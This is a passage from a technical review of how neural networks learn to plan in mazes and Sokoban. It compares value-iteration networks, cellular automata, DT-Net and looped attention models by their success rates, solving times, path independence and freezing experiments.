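Nardelli and colleagues trained all three designs by reinforcement learning and measured how often the agent reached the goal:

| Map | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, from the original VIN data | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
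| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

The VIN's score on the 16×16 maps is far below the 99.3% that Tamar and colleagues originally reported, partly because they got that figure by training on correct moves. They reported 82.5% with reinforcement learning. The training method can't explain the gap between VIN and MVProp, though, since both learned the same way.

*Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) makes the same criticism of VIN-style planners more bluntly. It says they plan without information about where moves lead from each square, and calls this "not consistent with the Bellman equations".

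Ishida and Henriques put the gate on moves instead of squares. Their network, CALVIN, predicts a number $A(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for whether action $a$ is available on square $s$, and multiplies the value coming from that direction by it:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,A(s,a)\sum_{s'} P(s'-s \mid a)\,V(s')$$

$P$ describes how each action moves the agent and is the same everywhere, as in a VIN. If $A$ is close to 0, almost no value propagates, and $R(s,a)$ becomes the penalty for a failed move. With this change, the share of states in which some move into a wall scored as well as a legal one dropped to 1.6%. On fully visible 15×15 mazes, CALVIN reached the goal in 99.0% of trials, compared with 75.6% for the VIN. The VIN's results had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across training runs.

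CALVIN has an extra training loss that compares its predicted movements with those in the example routes. In mazes that the agent had to explore, removing this loss cut the success rate from 92.2% to 8.3%, while removing a similar loss for $A$ cut it only to 84.1%. So even with the right equation built in, a network may not learn where each move leads if it is trained only to choose correct moves.

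### Replacing the maximum

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) gave up some of the VIN's resemblance to value iteration to make training easier. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, they described the VIN as a recurrent convolutional network with an unusual activation function, the maximum over channels, and argued that this function might be one reason VINs trained unreliably and depended heavily on their random starting weights. Their network, GPPN, keeps the repeated convolution but replaces the maximum with the gates of an LSTM.

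This makes the design similar to the Sokoban agent's DRC, which also combines convolutions with LSTM gates on every square. The main difference is that only GPPN was designed as a planner.

GPPN solved more mazes than the VIN. In Ishida and Henriques's 15×15 mazes, it reached the goal in 91.3% of trials, and in 96.6% when training gave more weight to moves near the goal. But they found that its internal maps could no longer be clearly interpreted as rewards and values. A gated network can store and combine information in many ways, and without the VIN's maximum operation, no channel has to contain the best neighbour's discounted value. A high maze score is therefore poor evidence that a network performs value iteration, even if its design was derived from that algorithm.

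VIN-style planning can work on irregular graphs as well as square grids. *Generalized Value Iteration Networks* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) replaced the ordinary convolution with one that works on such graphs, and used it to plan on real street networks.

### Value iteration with thousands of layers

Longer paths need more sweeps, and each sweep in a VIN is another layer to train through. As the training signal passes back through hundreds of layers, it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 30-layer VIN reached the goal in under 10% of 25×25 mazes whose shortest path was over 120 moves, and that simply increasing the depth to 300 layers also worked badly.

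Taking the maximum over actions contributes to the problem because it sends corrections back only through the winning action. Highway VIN adds layers that sometimes follow a random action during training, so that corrections reach more of the grid. At the end of each group of layers, a filter compares the result with that of a plain Bellman backup and keeps the larger, which discards results made worse by random actions. Another gate combines results from different depths and lets corrections skip the layers in between. After training, the extra layers always follow the best action, so they act like ordinary value-iteration sweeps. Highway VIN could be trained with up to 300 layers.

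A second 2024 design went much further. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, introduced the Dynamic Transition VIN, or DT-VIN (no relation to DT-Net, despite the name). It makes two main changes:

- **Kernels that depend on the maze.** A convolution looks at the 3×3 patch around each square and produces a separate set of transition weights for that square. This takes 324 learned weights instead of 36. The network then turns the transition weights into positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. Without this step, training failed completely.
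- **A loss that depends on path length.** If the shortest path in a training maze has $l$ moves, the network must give the correct move at every tenth layer from layer $l$ onwards. Earlier layers face no such demand, because the signal from the goal may not have arrived yet.

Like DT-Net's progressive loss, the second change trains the network to have useful results at several depths. But when the DT-VIN researchers applied the loss to every layer, whatever the path length, the network did worse than with no extra loss, probably because the early layers had to guess before any value could reach them.

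The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each network reached the goal, grouped by the length of the shortest path.

| Maze | Shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| 35×35 | 100–200 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 65.5 | 99.99 |
| 35×35 | 200–300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 99.8 |
| 100×100 | 1–600 | 45.1 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 99.98 |
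| 100×100 | 600–1,200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

On the 100×100 mazes, DT-VIN used 5,000 layers, while the other three did best with 600. A value that advances one square per layer gets only 600 moves from the goal in 600 layers, so the zeros for longer paths are unsurprising. But depth alone doesn't explain DT-VIN's success. With 600 layers on 35×35 mazes, it performed much worse when it used the same kernels on every square. Like MVProp and CALVIN, it needed an update that used information about local walls.

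*Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) describes a network that learns a navigation function instead of using value iteration. A navigation function assigns numbers to positions so that an agent can reach the goal by moving towards lower numbers, without getting stuck in a local minimum. The network's error stayed low on new mazes more complex than those in training. This error measures how far the learned function is from the correct one, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates above.

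### A search written by hand, and trained versions of it

A network can find shortest paths without taking a maximum over action values. The hand-written breadth-first search of Earle and colleagues finds shortest paths with simple local rules, using two floods and an age channel. Networks of this kind are called neural cellular automata.

Each flood channel's kernel has a 1 at the square itself and its four direct neighbours, and a 0 at the corners. A positive sum switches the square on. A wall subtracts 6 from a sum that can be at most 5, so the flood always stops there.

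To pick out the path by age, the network calculates for each direction

$$2\,(\text{neighbour's age} - \text{own age}) + \text{neighbour's path mark}$$

Because the path mark is 1 or 0 and ages are whole numbers, the result is −1 only when the neighbour is on the path and the ages differ by one in the right direction. A function made from three ReLUs detects this value and adds the square to the path. Only the order in which the floods arrived determines the choice between neighbours.

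Earle and colleagues then trained automata of the same general form from random weights. The training mazes were 16×16 grids with randomly placed walls and shortest paths averaging only about nine squares. The best automaton in their comparison of architectures had 96 hidden channels and 32 repetitions, and drew 96.3% of new paths perfectly. The best graph network, which treats all of a square's neighbours alike, drew 41.1% perfectly, and a fully connected network drew 2.7%.

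The same networks were tested on 32×32 mazes, where a blank answer scores 0 and a perfect one 100. The automaton scored 84.8, the graph network 43.9 and the fully connected network 0. Continually replacing easy training mazes with ones the automaton solved less well raised the score of a 128-channel version from 90.1 to 97.2.

Training doesn't find a correct search as reliably as these scores suggest, even though an automaton can easily represent one. In one set of five runs with shared weights and 128 channels, the average training score was 39.6 with a standard deviation of 54.2. Two successful runs and three that learned nothing would produce exactly those figures.

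The successful automata used a different method from the hand-written version. They first activated all the open squares, and the activity faded slowly with distance from the two ends. Then they strengthened the squares connecting the ends and gradually weakened the rest. The last stage looks a little like dead-end filling, but filling dead ends would not be enough in these mazes, because randomly placed walls often leave loops and open areas.

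The graph network performed poorly, even though it could in principle do flooding, which treats all four neighbours alike. Earle and colleagues suggest that the trained automata also used information about which neighbour a signal came from. The graph network's results are only a clue to what the automata learned, because most of these networks had not finished learning when training stopped.

### Parts to look for in other networks

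A network that nobody designed to plan may still develop some of the same parts. GPPN shows that a missing part rules little out, since it solves many mazes without an explicit maximum or a readable value map. Finding several parts that work together would be much better evidence. The designs above suggest looking for these:

- **A lasting signal at the goal.** In a VIN this is the reward map, which enters every sweep. Flooding needs a starting signal too, so this part alone doesn't distinguish the two.
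- **A gate at walls.** Changing an open square to a wall should stop values from passing through it, as in MVProp. If the front merely gets weaker there, the network may be using penalties.
- **Channels tied to directions.** Their kernels should have most of their weight on one neighbour. Training may spread a direction over several channels, especially in a network with many more channels than moves.
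- **A choice between directions.** Value iteration keeps the best option on each square. A network without a maximum could do something similar with LSTM gates, with pairs of ReLUs, or by having channels suppress one another.
- **Numbers that depend on distance.** Each open square should have a neighbour with a better value, all the way to the goal. The age channel in a flood also carries distance information, so the way the network updates these numbers matters as well.
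- **A read-out.** A VIN's read-out only compares moves on the agent's own square, whereas DT-Net's would have to mark the entire path.

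## Whether solving time grows with path length

The time a network takes to solve a maze gives some evidence about its procedure, even without examining its internals. A longer route should take more iterations if a signal has to travel along the passages, but length shouldn't matter if the network recognises the whole solution at once.

### Predictions for one corridor

Dead-end filling takes time too, but that time depends on the side branches, not on the main path. In a very simple maze, its predictions run opposite to those of value iteration:

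```
S a b c d
# # # # e
j i h g f
```

The eleven open squares form a single corridor. The start stays at S, and the goal can be on any other square. If the goal is $d$ moves from S, a value front starting at the goal reaches S after $d$ sweeps. The $10-d$ squares beyond the goal form a dead end, and dead-end filling closes one of them per round, beginning with j.

| Goal at | Moves from S | Sweeps for the value front | Rounds of dead-end filling |
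|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| e | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| g | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| j | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Moving the goal from a to j makes value iteration slower and dead-end filling faster, even though the walls stay the same. One-shot recognition would take the same time in every row.

A trained network wouldn't match these counts exactly. DT-Net can carry information up to two and a half squares per iteration, and it has to mark the path as well as find it. A value front that runs from goal to start, followed by a read-out back to the goal, takes about $2d$ steps. Two floods that meet in the middle, followed by a path that grows outward from the meeting point, take about $d$. Both times grow linearly with $d$, so timing can distinguish these methods from dead-end filling and one-shot recognition, but not from each other.

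A convolutional network needs a few iterations even for one-shot recognition, but the number of iterations depends on the width of the image, not the length of the path.

### Larger mazes and more iterations

The main timing evidence for mazes comes from Bansal and colleagues, who trained networks on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, then ran them for much longer on larger mazes. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved at the best iteration, averaged over several training runs.

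| Network | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and progressive loss | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| Recall only | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Progressive loss only | 86.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 85.6 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, as deep as 30 iterations | 38.2 | 0 |

On 59×59 mazes, the two kinds of network with recall reached their best scores after almost 1,000 iterations, more than 30 times as many as in training. They solved most of these mazes, while networks without recall solved none. The progressive loss mainly made training more reliable, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 15 percentage points to 0.7.

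The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Twenty of the other 26 answers had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. A signal that ran out of iterations halfway along a path would have left a much longer gap, so a lack of iterations probably doesn't explain these errors.

The largest example is a single 801×801 maze. Bansal and colleagues report 20,000 iterations for it in the main text and 10,000 in a caption, but they give the depth as 100,004 convolutional layers in both places. At five layers per iteration, that depth is consistent with 20,000 iterations.

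These averages leave out some failed training runs. Bansal and colleagues dropped any network that solved less than 99% of its training mazes, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) trained the same design ten times and averaged 91.1% on 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27.4 percentage points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one that mostly failed would give about those figures. The paper's own network, a convolutional LSTM with 53,000 weights instead of 784,000, solved 100% in all ten runs.

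Training a network to finish quickly can keep it from solving much larger mazes. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised long running times by weighting later errors more heavily. The resulting networks solved over 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, which are well beyond the training size, but none of the 59×59 mazes.

### Longer than the wiring requires

A 13×13 maze makes an image 32 pixels wide. After six iterations, every output pixel of DT-Net can depend on every input pixel, so a network that recognised the whole solution at once could finish at about that point. Bansal and colleagues found that their best type of network took 22 iterations on average.

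This suggests that the network spends most of its iterations on step-by-step work rather than on gathering information from the image. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 99% of the weight in training was on the answer after 30 iterations. Training therefore did little to reward earlier answers, and the network might have learned to use more iterations than it needed.

Some 13×13 mazes probably take much longer than average to solve, since accuracy kept improving slightly until iteration 70. Longer paths may be the reason, but the averages don't show which mazes were slow.

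### Restarting the computation

Besides swapping in the channels from another maze, Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the channels or set them all to zero. Networks without recall never recovered from these changes either. Those with recall took the following number of iterations on average to solve 13×13 mazes:

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | All zeros | Another maze's channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
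| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 28.8 |
| Recall only | 23.5 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 33.9 |

These recoveries are better evidence about the algorithm than the size results are. In value iteration, wrong starting values fade because every sweep recomputes every square. With a discount of 0.9, the largest error shrinks by at least a tenth per sweep. Textbook dead-end filling never reopens a square, so if it started with marks from another maze, any wrongly closed square on the path would stay closed. The hand-written flood of Earle and colleagues has a similar problem, because a square that has switched on stays on.

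The networks' recovery therefore rules out the simplest versions of filling and flooding, but not a learned version that reopens squares or lets old marks fade.

Bansal and colleagues also let the network solve a maze for 50 iterations and then moved the end two steps closer to the start. Networks with recall corrected their answers within very few iterations. All the main candidate algorithms predict this, so it is not strong evidence that the networks build on the existing solution. In dead-end filling, the two squares beyond the new end become a dead end and close in two rounds. In value iteration, the old values still rise towards the new end from almost everywhere, so only the last part of the path has to change.

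On the odd-or-even task with binary strings, the same researchers did measure recovery time against distance. After the network had solved a 48-digit string, they flipped one input digit, which reverses every answer from that digit to the end. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped digit moved closer to the end, as one would expect if the correction spreads along the string at a steady speed. The string length stayed the same, so only the distance could explain the change.

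### Path independence

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) reports a close connection between a network's ability to recover from a bad starting state and its ability to use extra iterations. A network is path independent if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. The "path" here is the sequence of internal states, not the route through the maze. For example, the rule $x_{t+1} = (x_t+1)/2$ is path independent because $x$ approaches 1 from any starting number, while the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t+1$ is not, because its result depends on both the starting number and the number of steps.

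To measure path independence, the researchers ran a network on a batch of problems until it settled, then ran it again with each problem starting from another problem's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states for the same problem, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, one network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. The researchers then searched for starting states that would mislead the networks as much as possible. From those states, the first network still solved every maze, while the second solved none.

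Across many trained networks, those with higher path-independence scores were also more accurate when run for much longer than in training. Anil and colleagues tested whether path independence was the cause by retraining 12 networks on the string task rather than on mazes. Starting some examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both path independence and accuracy, while penalizing path independence lowered both.

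Some networks trained with only five layers were far from solving the strings within that depth, but solved them perfectly when run for many more iterations after training. A network can therefore learn a useful step even if it never completes a solution during training.

Path independence doesn't require the channels to stop changing. One maze network fell into a repeating cycle of states. When the researchers used another numerical method to look for its resting state, it fell into a different cycle, but it solved more than 99.9% of mazes with both methods. Another network solved 99.96% of 9×9 mazes while its channels were still changing a lot. Solving time should therefore be measured from the output, because the channels may settle much later or never.

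Discounted value iteration is path independent, but so are many other procedures that gradually correct errors. A high path-independence score is therefore consistent with value iteration but does not show that a network uses it.

### Maze size and path length

Larger mazes usually have longer paths, but they also have deeper side branches and wider images. A loop-free maze always has 49 open cells at 9×9, 97 at 13×13, and 1,799 at 59×59, and every open cell off the path belongs to a side branch. If a network needs more iterations for larger mazes, the extra time could come from value propagation or dead-end filling, and part of it could come simply from the width of the image.

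The size results show that the networks use serial computation, in which later iterations build on earlier ones. A one-shot recogniser with a fixed running time would not keep finding correct paths as both the maze and the number of iterations grew. It is still unknown which serial procedure the networks use.

Comparing mazes of one size would partly separate the effect of path length from that of maze size. Bansal and colleagues don't report a regression of solving time on path length within a single size, and Anil and colleagues and Esteves and colleagues also group their main maze results by size. The missing data are, for each maze, the first iteration from which the answer stays correct, the path length, the depth of the deepest side branch and the straight-line distance between the ends. The regression would need all three maze measurements because, among mazes of one size, a longer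 path leaves fewer cells for side branches.

If solving time depended on both path length and branch depth, the network might be combining two processes, such as spreading a signal from the ends of the path and clearing the branches. The corridor test would isolate the effect of path length even better, because only the goal moves.

Esteves and colleagues come close to this kind of measurement in one example. They trained their network to output only the first move instead of the whole path, and compared its internal state at each iteration with its final state. The region that had stopped changing grew steadily. The network's single 3×3 convolution can carry information one pixel per iteration. At iteration 10, the state near the start reached its final value, and the network's prediction of the correct move, down, became certain.

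This is what we would expect if the network could not produce the answer until a front arrived. A settled region would also grow under dead-end filling, but it would start from the dead ends instead of the goal. One maze cannot show how solving time varies with distance.

A network that has to give only one move can more easily succeed without information from distant parts of the maze. On larger mazes, a feed-forward network gave the correct move 72% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing. This is probably because the walls around the start often leave only one or two possible moves. A fair timing test would exclude mazes where these walls reveal the correct move.

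### Thinking steps in Sokoban

Researchers can vary how much time the Sokoban agent has before its first move. Guez and colleagues reported that extra time at the start of an episode let the agent solve "considerably more problems". Bush and colleagues found that their own DRC agent also solved more levels with up to five thinking steps, in both a medium-difficulty set and a hard one.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent newly solved 6.9% of the levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without thinking. In another 19% of levels, it succeeded both with and without thinking but earned a higher total reward with thinking, and in 5% it succeeded both times but earned a lower one.

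In one level that became solvable with thinking time, the agent without it first moved a box one square to the right and then, while pushing a second box towards its target, blocked the way for a third. With six thinking steps, the agent placed the second box first and left room for the others.

Much of the benefit of extra thinking time seems to come from stopping the agent from taking the nearest reward when doing so keeps it from finishing the level. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without this extra time.

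Levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. All the levels have the same board size, so grid size can't explain this trend, although it can explain the one in the maze results. Solution length is only a rough counterpart of path length, because it counts all the agent's moves, including walks between boxes. Levels with longer solutions may also be harder in other ways. Thinking steps also helped DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer that runs once per move, but the levels that needed them did not have longer solutions than the rest.

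Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed with the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. The two were at most weakly related. The relationship would probably be closer if the agent searched through positions in a similar order. This result could still come from a search that judges positions differently, or from gradual improvement of a single plan.

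Most of the benefit of thinking steps developed within the first 70 million moves of a two-billion-move training run, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The agent was still getting better at medium levels without thinking steps, so the steps had less left to fix. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learned when to take time on its own.

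More thinking steps don't always help the Sokoban network solve a level. To test it on larger boards, the researchers replaced its fully connected head with a simpler read-out that works on any grid size. The network solved one large level only with 128 thinking steps, but it solved another with up to 16 and failed with 32 or more. DT-Net with recall can run for hundreds of extra iterations without losing its answer, but the Sokoban network evidently lacks that stability on unfamiliar boards.

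The clearest limit appeared in a series of zigzag levels, where the agent had to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a row of winding vertical lanes. It solved every board up to 15×15 and none from 16×16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route. A front that spreads reliably would only need more time on a longer route, so something other than speed must limit the network here, possibly a signal that weakens with distance.

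### Pacing

The agent sometimes takes extra time without being forced to. It walks in a circle back to where it began and touches no box. Taufeeque and colleagues used a version of the game in which each move lowers the reward by 0.1, so this circling looks wasteful. They suspected that it gave the network time to finish its plan, and tested this on 13,702 cycles from medium-difficulty levels.

Most cycles began within the first five moves, before the agent had done anything irreversible. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles, just before they began, with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of the levels, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 moves, the median solution length in the training set, so the cycle had served only to give it time.

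They also trained new agents that could stand still at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. When the penalty was smaller, the agents stood still more often, and their total time in cycles (including standing still) stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is what one would expect if the agents were accepting penalties to gain time.

The network's internal activity also changed during pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear decoder to read planned box moves from the activations, and found that plans were less accurate at the start of a pacing cycle than at comparable moments in other episodes. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed moves and false alarms, was 51% instead of 68%. The plans then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60, and grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37.

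Not every cycle serves this purpose. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, and the agent also walks in circles once a level is lost. A similar decoder did poorly at detecting cycles from the activations, so the network may have no explicit signal for "take more time". Training may instead have made harmless moves more likely while the plan is incomplete.

### Looped models on 30×30 mazes

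More recent work on iteration has focused on looped models that mostly use attention instead of convolution. With attention, every square can receive information from every other square in a single step, so distance alone does not require more steps. If such a model still needed more steps for longer paths, that would be better evidence of serial computation than the same result in a convolutional network.

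A common test is Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes selected for their long solution paths. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (Suleymanzade, Lee et al., 2026) compares several models on it. A model with 27 million weights that directly predicts the path solves none of the mazes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has the same number of weights but updates its internal state repeatedly, solves 74.5%. The Tiny Recursive Model solves 85.3% with about 7 million weights, and a looped model called FPRM solves 87.0%.

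Their own model, which turns random noise into a solution while updating an internal state, scores 86.7%. Running it five times and keeping the answer it rates most likely to be correct raises this only to 86.9%. Repeated updates within a run evidently matter much more here than repeated runs.

The gap between 0% and 74.5% suggests that these mazes are hard to solve without serial computation, although the two models also differ in training and design. The scores don't show how the number of steps depends on path length. Maze-Hard would be a good dataset for testing this, because all its mazes are the same size.

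The clearest results on extra steps come from Sudoku. Suleymanzade and colleagues raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 74.5% with 8 steps to 97.9% with 128. Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, trained a looped model with at most about 20 outer steps and ran it on Sudoku for up to about 20,000 steps without a drop in accuracy. A version with attention solved about 80% of Maze-Hard after about 40 minutes of training. Hakimi attributes the remaining errors to the limited training set.

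In one maze that Hakimi followed step by step, the model seemed to find a path first and then improve it. A front that spreads evenly from the goal would have nothing to improve, because the first route by which it reaches the start is already a shortest one. Attention models may therefore solve mazes by a serial method quite unlike value propagation, even if their solving times also grow with path length.

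Hakimi also defines a useful measure, steps-to-solve, as the first step at which the answer passes a check and then stays stable. The check is necessary because a model can settle on a wrong answer. Suleymanzade and colleagues found that the Tiny Recursive Model failed on 12.6% of the Sudoku puzzles they examined. In 12% of those failures its internal state settled on a wrong solution, and in the rest it never settled.

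## Watching maze networks fill in their answers

Drawing a network's provisional answer after every iteration shows which squares settle first, which a single solving time per maze can't show. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) includes a series of these drawings for an early network trained to solve small mazes in six iterations, and presents it as an example of sequential problem solving. A later series, for DT-Net's design, suggests a specific procedure.

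### Positive and negative signals

In February 2023, one researcher trained a network of this design on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and drew the output after each of 40 iterations. The drawings show each pixel's score for being on the path minus its score for being off it, so a positive number means "on the path" and a negative number means "off the path". From these drawings, the researcher concluded that the network works roughly like this:

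1. The start and the goal turn positive. Other open squares with walls on three sides turn negative.
2. Both signs spread along the passages.
3. A junction stays undecided until all its branches but one have a sign.
4. If those signs are all negative, the junction turns negative, and the negative signal continues into the last branch. If one of them is positive, the junction turns positive, and the positive signal continues instead.

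This is a version of dead-end filling that also marks the path, starting from its two ends. In the ten-square maze from earlier, it takes three rounds:

```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d # #
```

| Round | Newly positive | Newly negative | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, G | z | a, b, c, d, e, x, y |
| 1 | a, e | y | b, c, d, x |
| 2 | d | x | b, c |
| 3 | b, c | – | – |

Square b is the only junction. In round 2 it has a positive neighbour, a, but it can't turn positive yet because both x and c are undecided at the start of the round. Once x is negative, the path can only continue through c.

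The procedure needs one more rule to work in every loop-free maze. Once two branches of a junction are positive, any others should turn negative, because the path uses only two. Suppose the side branch is 20 squares longer. The positive signal from the goal then reaches c in round 3, long before the side branch has closed, so b has two positive neighbours and one undecided one. Without the extra rule, step 4 would wrongly send a positive signal into the side branch.

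All of this is based on one displayed maze. The researcher inferred the rule from the drawings and didn't test it by changing the maze or the network's channels. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) also mentions in passing a recurrent convolutional network that "seems to solve acyclic mazes" by discarding squares with only one remaining neighbour. The paper gives no data for this, and mentions it while listing hypotheses about a different kind of model.

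### Elimination instead of distance

In a drawing, this process looks much like value iteration, because in both a front moves along the passages. But the fronts carry different information. In the ten-square maze, value iteration gave squares a and x the same number because both are five moves from the goal. The signs in the drawings differ for these two squares, because a is on the path and x is not.

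A negative sign means that neither the start nor the goal lies further along that branch, so the path can't go there. This holds for branches of any length, since the rule spreads eliminations and doesn't measure distance.

The two methods would also produce their answers at different times. Value iteration can't start reading out the path until its front reaches the start, so the output shouldn't reliably indicate the path before then. With elimination, the squares next to the start and the goal can turn positive almost immediately, and the answer grows during the computation. The drawings fit elimination better. This evidence isn't decisive, because a network could also use a simple shortcut to mark the corridor leading away from each end, where there is no choice of route.

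A better test would use a maze whose path has two junctions close to its ends, each with a side branch 20 squares long. A value front passes both junctions without stopping. Under elimination, the positive signals stop at the two junctions, and the squares between them stay undecided until one side branch has closed, in about round 20. With only one junction there would be no delay, because the positive signals could meet there from both sides. Solving time under elimination can therefore depend on both the path and the side branches, whereas in textbook dead-end filling it depends only on the side branches.

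The drawings show only what the output stage computes from the 128 channels, so a value front could in principle cross the maze in some of those channels without affecting the output.

### Comparing the steps

Knutson and colleagues distinguish between a network that matches an algorithm's final outputs and one that also matches its intermediate steps, since two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways. In their own tests, DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling on 98.8% of mazes. They also cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) as providing "some evidence" that the two agree step by step.

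If the match held over many mazes, it would be stronger evidence than the single series of drawings. But DT-Net can cover more than one square per iteration, so the order in which squares close is more informative than the exact iteration at which each one closes. In a side branch, dead-end filling should always close the square at the tip first and the one beside the junction last.

*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent convolutional networks trained to display the steps of search strategies inspired by classical algorithms. The networks reproduced those strategies in testing, but they did worse than networks trained end to end in every test of generalisation. Their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology, whichever strategy they had learned. DT-Net's intermediate answers developed without this kind of training, so the result doesn't directly undermine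 them. But it does show that a network can produce a recognisable sequence of steps using a procedure that fails on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

### Freezing a pixel when its answer arrives

If a square's answer is final once it appears, the network should be able to stop updating that square. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested this on the DT-Net released by Bansal and colleagues. They first ran the network normally for 120 iterations and noted when each pixel's predicted label last changed, which they called the arrival of its answer. On average, answers arrived after 6.2 iterations in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes.

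They then ran the network again. At each pixel's arrival time, they froze the pixel by saving its channel values and writing them back after every later iteration, while the remaining pixels continued to update. In other runs they froze each pixel one, two or four iterations later. As a control, they saved each pixel's answer on arrival but left its channels free to change. The table gives the number of mazes solved at iteration 120, out of 32 per size.

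| Treatment | 9×9 | 33×33 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 32 | 19 |
| Answers saved, channels left free | 32 | 19 |
| Frozen on arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Frozen 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Frozen 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |

The saved answers were correct, so the failures come from freezing the channels too early. After a pixel's label becomes correct, its channels take a few more iterations to provide information that other pixels need and that the visible label doesn't contain.

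This differs from textbook dead-end filling, in which a closed square never changes again and affects its neighbours only by being closed. There are at least two possible explanations. One is that the label changes as soon as one score overtakes the other, even by a tiny amount, while neighbouring pixels may respond only to a stronger signal. Another is that the channels may briefly hold information about timing or direction that neighbours need to continue the front. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that the transformers in their main experiments hold timing or order information, but their tests don't separate this from other explanations.

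Those transformers show more clearly how the damage begins. They read a list of 32 instructions and work out the state after each one, and the answer for instruction n first appears at loop n. When the researchers froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, the first two answers stayed correct but the third began to fail, although its input differed only in that position 1 had missed one update. In one group of models, the third answer's accuracy fell to 68%, and errors then accumulated along the list.

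Among mazes that the maze network could solve in a normal run, a delay of four iterations worked almost as well on 33×33 mazes as on 9×9 ones. The necessary delay therefore seems to depend on the network's local step rather than on maze size. A delay of two iterations was much less reliable on the larger mazes, perhaps because they have more places for an error and a single wrong pixel makes the answer wrong.

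The short delay also suggests that the output follows the computation fairly closely. Under the elimination account, a pixel in a long side branch could have the label "off the path" from the beginning, long before the negative signal passed through it. Freezing that pixel after four more iterations would then block the signal. Since 18 of the 19 larger mazes were still solved, such blocking can't be common, and labels probably settle at about the time the signal passes. The test doesn't rule out value iteration, though, because a value front would already have passed through the path by the time a read-out labelled its squares, and blocking it in a side branch would do no harm.

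The researchers also froze all pixels at iteration 30. With this cutoff, the network solved every 9×9 maze but none of the 33×33 mazes. The average pixel in a 33×33 maze had its final label by iteration 20, so the last pixels to settle took much longer than average. A series of drawings that ends at iteration 40 may miss some of these late changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested one trained network and froze wall pixels as well as passages. In a 9×9 maze, 196 of the image's 576 pixels are open, and the rest belong to walls or the border. Convolutions read wall pixels too, so the network may use the channels at those pixels to store or pass on information. Freezing only the passages, or only the side branches, would show more precisely where the late updates matter.

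### Channels that keep changing

In an ordinary run, DT-Net's channels usually keep changing even after its answer has settled. Knutson and colleagues ran it for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 iterations. They treated the full set of channel values at each iteration as a point in a high-dimensional space and counted the clusters and loops the points formed. A network that has stopped changing gives one cluster and no loops, while one that alternates between two states gives two clusters.

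DT-Net settled into a single state on 15 of the 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones, up to 59×59. It alternated between two states on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and on 88 to 100 mazes at each larger size. A few runs moved between two loops. The output was still correct, and whether the channels settled was unrelated to accuracy.

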